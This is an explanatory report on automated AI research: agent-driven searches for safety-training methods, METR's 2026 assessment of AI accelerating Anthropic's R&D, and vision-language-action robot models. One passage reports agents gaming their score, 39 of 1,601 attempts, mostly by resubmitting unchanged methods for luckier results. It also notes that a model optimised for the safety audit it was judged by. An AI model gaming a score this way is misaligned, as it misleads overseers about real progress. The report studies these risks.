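closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

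If a model resisted 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards, it had closed half the gap to 100%. The evaluator then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement. A method that closed 90%, 60% and 0% of three gaps would therefore score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 50%. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

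The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. For each of the seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea.

That comparison strongly favours the agents. The researchers could not test their ideas and improve them, while the agents could learn from every result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, and luck usually inflates the best of many noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They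 emphasise the scale at which agents can supply promising methods. At their figure of $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the GPUs. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled the training of a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this audit, so the real gap is probably larger.

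### What a score makes possible

Because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. Chen's agents received a score after each attempt, so they could see whether it was better than the last one, keep any improvement and build on it, as AlphaEvolve does. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received pages of criticism that mixed fatal problems with trivial ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight.

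The successful searches were also narrow. AlphaEvolve can change only the marked parts of a program, and Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. Chen's agents had more freedom but made little use of it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. Agents that tried a wider range of ideas or started from a human researcher's idea did no better. When the score is good and the test is easy to run, persistence can make up for a lack of originality. On the NeurIPS questions, the agents needed a new approach after their first ideas failed, and trying small variations did not produce one.

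People chose the question in every case, including the two that ended in rejection. But in the successful cases they had also decided exactly what would count as an answer, which can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the constraints and scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

It is therefore easy to overestimate how independent an agent has been. Anthropic describes as "open-ended" a project in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its supervisor. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer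 cleanly to production-scale models. Kirgis and colleagues class the project as a task with an automatic score, which seems more accurate than "open-ended".

Scoring can also reward cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. Such cheating is fairly easy to detect when the task has clear rules. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the greater danger is in safety research that is hard to check, where agents could produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices. The graders of the two NeurIPS papers saw the faults at once, but they had spent months on the same questions.

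AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing score, and developers could use a reliable one as a reward in reinforcement learning. The agents' own reviewer rejected drafts that deserved rejection, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts.

How much these results matter for the pace of AI development depends on how much of the work can be scored automatically. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, agents can already do much of the work without good research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Neither study measured the effect on a whole company, which METR tried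 to assess at Anthropic in 2026.

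## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages and on 5 November published the parts that Anthropic allowed. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was now the main reason.

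### What METR saw and what it could publish

The work occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the material that Anthropic supplied. It included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on them
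- the history of algorithmic efficiency and model strength, both for pre-training and for reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which members of staff had contributed which advances
- staff surveys, by team, on how much AI helped
- lines of code, pull requests and spending on running AI agents
- internal documents about research contributions that AI had made on its own

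METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information. As Markus Brinsa, a consultant, points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

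In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which they did. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

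Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks METR worries about. That is a good argument for hiding training methods, but a weaker one for hiding rough totals, such as how fast the research staff has grown.

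### Two years of progress in one

The main public measurement uses AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic bases mostly on internal benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two years.

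The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated such models by the day most employees could use them. According to Zvi, adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card (the safety document that accompanies a release).

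They also help show whether Anthropic's pace has changed for good, which is a more important question. The public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by a return to the old pace. Suppose a company gains 29 points in a year after years of gaining 15. It will gain another 29 next year if its pace has changed for good, but only 15 if one big advance gave it the extra 14.

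Given the later models, a single jump is probably not the whole explanation, but it may be part of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos fitted the data quite well if the slope also became 1.63 times as steep. dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and took them to be other versions of those models. If so, the internal models provide less independent evidence than they would if they were all separate models.

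METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also understates the full uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

| Measure | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
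| AECI, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence, and METR attributes it to most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project. The conclusion is a little more credible because METR had previously considered a marked acceleration unlikely, since research gets harder and progress depends on growing compute.

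### What "80% of the acceleration" means

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress by October 2026, not 80% of the progress itself.

By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic has recently gained about 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15, so the acceleration is 14 points a year. Additional help from AI accounts for 80% of that, or about 11 points, and other changes account for the remaining 3. Without the additional help, Anthropic would gain 18 points a year, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

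In general, if progress is G times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, AI multiplies the pace by

G / (1 + (1 − s)(G − 1))

| Overall pace (G) | AI's effect if s is 50% | AI's effect if s is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |

Uncertainty about the overall pace matters at least as much here as uncertainty about AI's share. All these figures also slightly understate AI's total effect, because AI already helped researchers somewhat before October 2025.

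The 80% figure applies to October 2026, not the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. This is plausible, given how much coding agents improved during 2026. But it also means that the first months of the new trend are poor evidence that AI caused the acceleration, even though they help establish that it happened.

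### Compute, hiring and lucky discoveries

METR is most confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute had kept growing, but its growth rate had not increased. Tripling training compute every year adds roughly the same number of index points every year, which can explain a steady rise but not a doubling of the pace.

Besides AI, the remaining possible explanations for the faster growth in scores are hiring, better data, experiment compute and individual discoveries. The records METR obtained can help test several of these. If hiring were the cause, for example, the number of researchers should have started growing faster at around the same time as the scores. If a few discoveries were the cause, the records of who contributed what should show a handful of large advances, and progress should slow again once Anthropic had used them. Scores kept rising across Models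 2 to 4, which is evidence against a single lucky discovery but not against several.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

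The public cannot find out why METR chose 80% because Anthropic redacted the reasons, as Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. The public evidence shows only that AI could be the main cause.

An alternative explanation is that more money could have given Anthropic more compute for experiments, which METR's published finding about training compute doesn't rule out. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Revenue pays for compute, and a laboratory that suddenly has many more chips for trying out ideas might speed up even if its researchers worked as before.

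### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, with good reason. People who like a tool are probably more likely to vote, and METR's 2025 trial had shown that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. Redwood Research had considered even the earlier claim of fourfold productivity very unlikely, if it meant that staff worked four times as fast at everything.

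A large gain in productivity would still be compatible with a pace that only doubled. Cotra shows why in three steps.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
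2. In a simple model where experiments and researchers matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. Making it two to three times as fast therefore takes a productivity gain of four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, she thinks, it may need to be about ten times.

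Ten is close to the twelve in the Slack polls, but this is weak confirmation. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and slightly different assumptions would give a very different number. Running the first two steps in the other direction, with algorithms providing half of normal progress, gives:

| Researchers' productivity | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
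| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The top row is Kwa's central guess for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. It gives a pace at the bottom of METR's range. AI could have doubled the pace by October only if productivity rose very quickly over the summer or Kwa's guess was too low. If neither is true, AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

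A doubled pace of progress would fade if AI's help stopped improving, so it isn't the same as self-sustaining acceleration. METR found no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would hold progress back over the next 12 months, so it saw a significant risk of further acceleration. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

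### Speeding up or catching up?

The best public objection comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast. Since each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later.

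If AI agents were the cause, we might expect progress in the industry's best models to have sped up a second time. The public data show little sign of this. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the record ECI score rose by about 16 points a year, only slightly faster than the trend since 2024. Including unreleased models might change this result, but nobody outside the companies can do that.

METR's own figure of 1.4 times, from the analysis that includes all developers' models, supports the same conclusion. METR offers two explanations for why this figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the old trend too shallow and the acceleration look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its models alone give the cleaner measurement. The first explanation would favour 1.4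 and the second 1.9, and the published evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

There are two replies to nostalgebraist. Anthropic already had a model that could reason at length in February 2025, eight months before the change in its trend, so a simple delay doesn't explain the timing very well (though the company may have needed that long to train such models on a large scale). METR also had access to Anthropic's records of progress in reinforcement learning, where a late gain from reasoning should have been visible, and still concluded that AI was the main cause by October 2026. This is some evidence for anyone who trusts METR's judgement, but it can't persuade anyone else, because the records are secret.

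The two sides also agree on more than it seems. METR lists an unusually low growth rate before late 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, and accepts that other causes were important at first. Their disagreement is about the past few months. More data should help resolve it. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should now stay roughly constant. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep increasing, and other companies with equally good agents should speed up too.

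Before METR's study, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discussed a related objection, that Claude Mythos Preview might have jumped ahead because it belonged to a new, larger class of models than Opus and used more compute than the trend would predict. In that case, progress might slow again later. METR's finding on training compute answers this directly, since METR had the compute figures and the blog did not. The same post raised the possibility that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on its own index.

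### Progress on tasks that someone can grade

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Progress on messier work may have accelerated less, or not at all. The success rates that Naam collected from OpenAI and Google, and the agents that failed to write acceptable papers for NeurIPS, suggest that results on gradable tasks poorly predict results on other work.

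However, METR also sees reasons why its estimate could be too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, lists them: some growth rates have recently risen further, AI is taking over more research tasks, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. The last reason is the opposite of the objection. It's quite possible that models improve more slowly at messy tasks and still become useful more quickly, because a small gain in reliability can be enough to let people stop supervising an agent.

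METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, not by working independently. McCandlish similarly summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An assistant may only need to be good at well-specified tasks, since a researcher can turn a vague problem into several clear ones before handing them over.

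### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Whether the pace has doubled matters in practice because Anthropic wrote a similar test into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dealing with dangerous capabilities. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

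Anthropic's statements moved towards this threshold over the year. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, which relied partly on a small staff survey and ignored the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In June, Anthropic warned that its eightfold rise in code output almost certainly overstated its true productivity gain.

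Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, partly because its best tests for the relevant skills had become saturated, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

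METR had read a private version, which was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

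In September, METR (2026) published a smaller check on Claude Opus 5.5. METR tested the model on five tasks over ten working days to judge whether using it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. According to Zvi, the estimate in the model's system card is a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

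In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that it already has. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

Whether Cotra is right depends largely on the choice of baseline. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate from before AI mattered. If Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly in 2024 and 2025, doubling that rate is a smaller acceleration than the policy seems to require, and at 1.4 times, the threshold would still be some way off. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR vouches only for well-specified tasks. However, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it merely expects the doubling, and the second condition requires only that AI's role be plausible.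 Since the central estimate is about two, "may imminently meet" looks like cautious wording.

### Claude as research leader and OpenAI's research intern

Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which tracks who does the work instead of how fast the models improve. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

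Benjamin Todd has extrapolated the company's data and projects that Claude would lead Anthropic's research as a whole by mid-2027. But a rise in the share of research Claude leads doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26% refers to working time, Claude now does this part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Supervision would reduce this gain, and AI's help with the other 74% would increase it. Claude could also lead many routine projects while people still led the few that determine how good the next model is.

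On 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The milestone is easier to meet than it sounds, because an intern works under direction and can have a good deal of help. OpenAI's figures for October show that agents working on their own failed to complete most tasks of four to eight hours. The milestone also isn't directly tied to the pace of progress. A laboratory with a capable intern could still spend most of its time waiting for training runs, while another could double its pace using assistants that never finish a three-day task alone. No outside group has examined OpenAI's research as METR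 examined Anthropic's, so readers have to rely on the company for both the definition of the milestone and the date it was reached.

### What companies could measure and publish

In its review of the February risk report, METR asked Anthropic to survey more people, frame its questions differently and offer finer-grained answer choices. It also recommended publishing indicators that would give earlier warning than surveys do. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey. Redwood Research asked to what extent the claim of fourfold productivity was the company's official view.

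Success rates for real tasks would be one such indicator. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that he used hardly any data from Anthropic because it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Comparable figures from both companies, broken down by task length and by whether a person stepped in, would show whether Anthropic's agents are better at messy work or only at benchmarks.

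To separate AI's effect from other causes, outsiders would need to know how much the inputs to research have grown. A company could publish its research headcount, experiment compute and spending on AI agents as multiples of their level in, say, January 2025. This would let others repeat part of METR's reasoning while revealing little about the company's training methods. The company could also publish the date on which most staff first used each internal model, which would show how far public information lags behind internal use.

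Zvi would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the full report from Anthropic, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. McCandlish prefers to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, which Anthropic has promised to do. That would let METR or a similar group follow the data from month to month, but it wouldn't help the public much if the company could still redact most of what the evaluators found.

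An experiment would measure the effect of AI more directly than any of these figures. A company could give each new internal model to a random half of its research teams a month before the others and compare how much the two groups achieved. Teams share ideas and code, so the comparison would probably understate the effect, and a month is short for research. But the company would have a measurement instead of emoji votes, and researchers might object less to waiting a month for a better model than METR's volunteers did to working without AI.

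## Robots controlled by general-purpose models

All the AI work described so far takes place on a computer. A robot putting a plate in a sink also has to move its arm, and a model that has learned only from text and pictures has no experience of that. Since 2023, researchers have tried to bring the progress in language models to robots by training the same kind of model to produce movements.

### Turning an instruction into a movement

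A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it by imitation on recordings of robots doing tasks, each labelled with an instruction such as "open the drawer". Given the images and the instruction, the model has to predict the movement that the robot made next.

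Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, gave this kind of model its name. They worked at Google DeepMind and wrote movements in the same form as text. For each direction in which the robot's hand can move or turn, they divided the range into 256 equal steps and assigned each step a token. In one example, the instruction was "I'm hungry". The model first wrote a plan, to pick up a chocolate bar, and then eight numbers:

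| Output | What it controls |
|---|---|
| 1 | The signal for ending the task |
| 128, 124, 136 | Change in the hand's position along three axes |
| 121, 158, 111 | Change in the hand's rotation around three axes |
| 255 | The gripper |

Numbers near the middle of the range mean little movement. If the hand could move up to 10 cm in either direction (an invented figure), 136 would move it about 7 mm. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the model produces the next eight numbers. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre, and could repeat this cycle only one to three times a second.

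That is too slow for folding a shirt. π0, from the American company Physical Intelligence, controls a robot at up to 50 movements a second, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, explain. It plans 50 movements at once, and each can have up to 18 numbers, one for every joint, gripper or wheel direction. Written RT-2's way, that would be 900 tokens, one after another. π0 instead produces the whole trajectory together by flow matching, a method also used to generate images. It starts with random numbers and shifts them towards a sensible trajectory in ten steps:

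A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 × v

A is the list of movements, and τ runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (the finished trajectory). The model predicts v, the direction of change, from the images, the instruction, the robot's joint angles and the current A. Suppose a joint should turn to 30 degrees and its random starting value is −10. The correct direction is 40, so each of ten steps adds 4 degrees to reach 30. Developers train the model by mixing recorded trajectories with random noise and having it predict the direction back to the recording.

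The random start helps when people do the same task in different ways. If half the people in the recordings reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements goes straight through the cup. Flow matching can produce either route, depending on the random numbers it starts with.

### What web images and text add

RT-2's robot recordings came from 13 robots that spent 17 months in an office kitchen, mostly picking things up, moving them and opening drawers. Brohan and colleagues compared it with RT-1, an earlier model that used the same recordings but had no pre-training on web images and text together. They ran about 6,000 trials across all their experiments. The two RT-2 figures are for versions built on different vision-language models:

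| Setting | RT-1 | RT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 92% | 91% and 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% and 62% |
| The hardest unfamiliar rooms | 14% | 35% and 33% |
| Instructions that need outside knowledge | 17% | 60% and 40% |

Web pre-training made no difference on familiar tasks but nearly doubled success on unfamiliar ones. The last row includes instructions unlike any in the robot recordings, such as moving an apple to the number 3, moving a can to the person with glasses, or following a request in Spanish.

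A recording can show how to close a gripper around a can, but it covers only the objects in the kitchen where it was made. The web has many pictures of strawberries near the word "strawberry", so a model trained on them can apply a familiar grasp to a strawberry no robot has ever handled. When Brohan and colleagues trained a smaller version of RT-2 from scratch, it succeeded in only 9% of unfamiliar cases, compared with 42% when it started from a web-trained model. Including web data during robot training helped a little more, probably because the model then forgot less of what it had learned.

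But RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data. It did badly at folding towels, wiping with them, and grasping objects by a particular part, such as the handle. In a tabletop experiment, it found the right pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table.

### Learning from other robots' recordings

Pooling recordings is one way to get more examples of robot movements. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recordings of 22 types of robot. They retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine types of robot arm and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

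In one test, Google's robot attempted skills that appeared only in the recordings of a different, smaller arm. RT-2 succeeded in 27.3% of trials, and the version trained on the pooled data succeeded in 75.8%. When the researchers left out the smaller arm's dataset, the figure fell to 42.8%, so much of the gain came from that arm's data. Pooling made almost no difference on unfamiliar objects and backgrounds (62% before and 61% after), presumably because web data had already supplied most of what the model needed to recognise them.

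Pooling data also made small models perform worse. On tasks Google's robot had already been trained on, RT-1's success rate fell from 92% to 73% when it was trained on data from all the robots, while the much larger RT-2 stayed at 91%.

π0 used about 10,000 hours of Physical Intelligence's own recordings, from seven robot set-ups and 68 broad tasks, plus the pooled data. Straight after this training, it scored almost perfectly at folding a flat T-shirt and at an easy version of clearing a table, with ten trials per task. Both tasks were in its training data. Black and colleagues then trained it further on between five and more than 100 hours of careful recordings for each harder job. These jobs took 5 to 20 minutes, and one was to take crumpled clothes out of a bin and fold them into a stack.

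This was fast progress, since RT-2 had been unable to fold a towel 15 months earlier. Most of it probably came from the recordings and the smoother control rather than from better language models. The ordinary, messier recordings also mattered, because a model trained only on perfect demonstrations never learns how to recover from mistakes such as dropping a sock.

### Homes the robot has never entered

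Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested two wheeled, two-armed robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. There were ten trials per task, and most attempts lasted two to five minutes. The researchers describe the robots as consistently successful.

The model first chooses a small step, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it. Only 400 hours of its training data showed mobile robots doing housework, and in the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as fixed robot arms and the web. Leaving out the other robots' data made the model much worse. Leaving out web data made no clear difference to overall scores in mock rooms, but the model then did far worse with kinds of objects missing from the robot recordings.

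Black and colleagues also varied the number of places in the mobile-robot recordings from 3 to 104, keeping the number of examples the same. Performance generally improved with more places. With all 104, the model did about as well in the mock rooms as one that had trained in those rooms. Training in about a hundred homes may be enough to prepare a robot to work in a new one, at least for tidying.

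"Consistently successful" could mislead, however, because the score was roughly the share of steps completed. Suppose a robot has four plates to move and an 85% chance with each. Its average score is 85%, but it clears all four only 52% of the time. The sample was also small. With only ten trials, a robot that succeeds in eight could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Some failures were basic, such as struggling with an unfamiliar drawer handle, failing to see a spill hidden behind the robot's own arm, or repeatedly opening and closing a drawer.

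Google DeepMind built robot models on Gemini in 2025. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons in words before moving and can transfer motions between different robots. Both abilities build on earlier work, in which RT-2 wrote short plans and Open X-Embodiment showed that skills could transfer from one robot arm to another.

*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a later, stronger claim by the company Figure. Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. In September 2026 it reported a 56% success rate, counting a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. This is a stricter measure than π0.5's, in ten times as many homes. But a 56% success rate is still far from useful. A robot with three independent chores a day would finish all of them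 on about one day in six.

Every success rate so far was reported by the people who built the system and chose the tasks. Nobody can rank π0.5 against Figure's robots from these numbers, because the homes, chores and scoring all differ. Shared benchmarks would help, and *RoboDojo* (2026) is one attempt, with tests in simulation and on real robots. Results also depend heavily on the test setup. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), general-purpose robot models are usually more sensitive to a change in the camera's viewpoint or in the starting positions of the robot and objects than to new lighting or backgrounds. This fits the RT-2 results, since web photographs show objects in many kinds of light but not how far a particular arm has to reach when its camera is lowered by 5 cm.

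### What humanoids do at work

Videos of humanoids are poor evidence of what the robots can do, because viewers may be unable to tell whether a robot is acting on its own, repeating a rehearsed routine or being controlled remotely by a person. A laboratory test at least produces a success rate, although the developer picks the tasks and can reset the room after a failure. Paid work is usually harder to fake, because the customer could hire a person or buy an ordinary machine instead. Early customers may still accept poor performance because they want to learn about the technology or like the publicity.

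The best-documented industrial jobs are narrow ones, and the figures appear to come mainly from the companies involved:

| Robot and site | Job | Reported output |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW in Spartanburg, USA | Placing sheet-metal parts for welding | 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours |
| Leju's Kuavo, ZhaoFeng Mechanical, China | Loading parts for wheel bearings | Over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours |
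| Agility's Digit, a GXO warehouse in Georgia, USA | Moving containers | Over 100,000 containers |

volny.centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes the BMW pilot. Over 11 months, Figure 02 did a single task in an area prepared and monitored for it, while the people around it switched between tasks and dealt with anything unusual. It placed one part about every 50 seconds. That is a respectable test of endurance, even if it amounts to only about 26 hours a week. It tells us little about whether the robot was worth having, because carmakers hardly ever publish how long a person takes for the same job.

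City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the humanoid robot at the Chinese factory takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. At that pace, a humanoid would have to work about 20 hours a day to match one person's eight-hour shift. The factory uses humanoids anyway because its production lines change often and a fixed arm can't easily adapt.

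The success rate there is above 98%, which is excellent by the standards of home robots but could still mean up to two failures an hour on a production line. The running time is more surprising, because it implies that the robots stood idle most of the time. If the roughly dozen robots worked 1,000 hours in total, each worked about 80 hours in a year, or two ordinary working weeks. If each robot worked 1,000 hours, they loaded only about five parts an hour.

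The evidence that Digit does ordinary paid work is stronger, because Agility has also contracted to supply it as a service to Toyota's Canadian factories. *Los robots humanoides están por llegar al trabajo*, in Entrepreneur en Español, says only that Digit "supposedly" moved the 100,000 containers, and it promotes a company that makes sensors for robots, so its account deserves some caution.

These jobs are also a poor test of general-purpose models. A robot that places the same part in the same fixture 90,000 times needs good hardware and reliable control, but little ability to understand new instructions. Robots in paid use do the most repetitive work, and the most flexible ones are still being tested.

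### Touch or data?

Roboticists disagree about what is holding robots back. Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, stresses touch and dexterity. When people handle an object, their skin constantly detects pressure and slipping, and they adjust their grip without thinking. Video records none of this. If Brooks is right, no amount of video alone would teach a robot how hard to pull when buttoning a shirt.

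Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and one of the many authors of *Open X-Embodiment*, emphasises the shortage of data, and has put the gap between language models and robots at about 100,000 years. It's easy to arrive at a figure of this size. Suppose a language model trains on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need

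11.25 trillion / 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 89,000 years

π0's 10,000 hours of recordings come to a little over one year.

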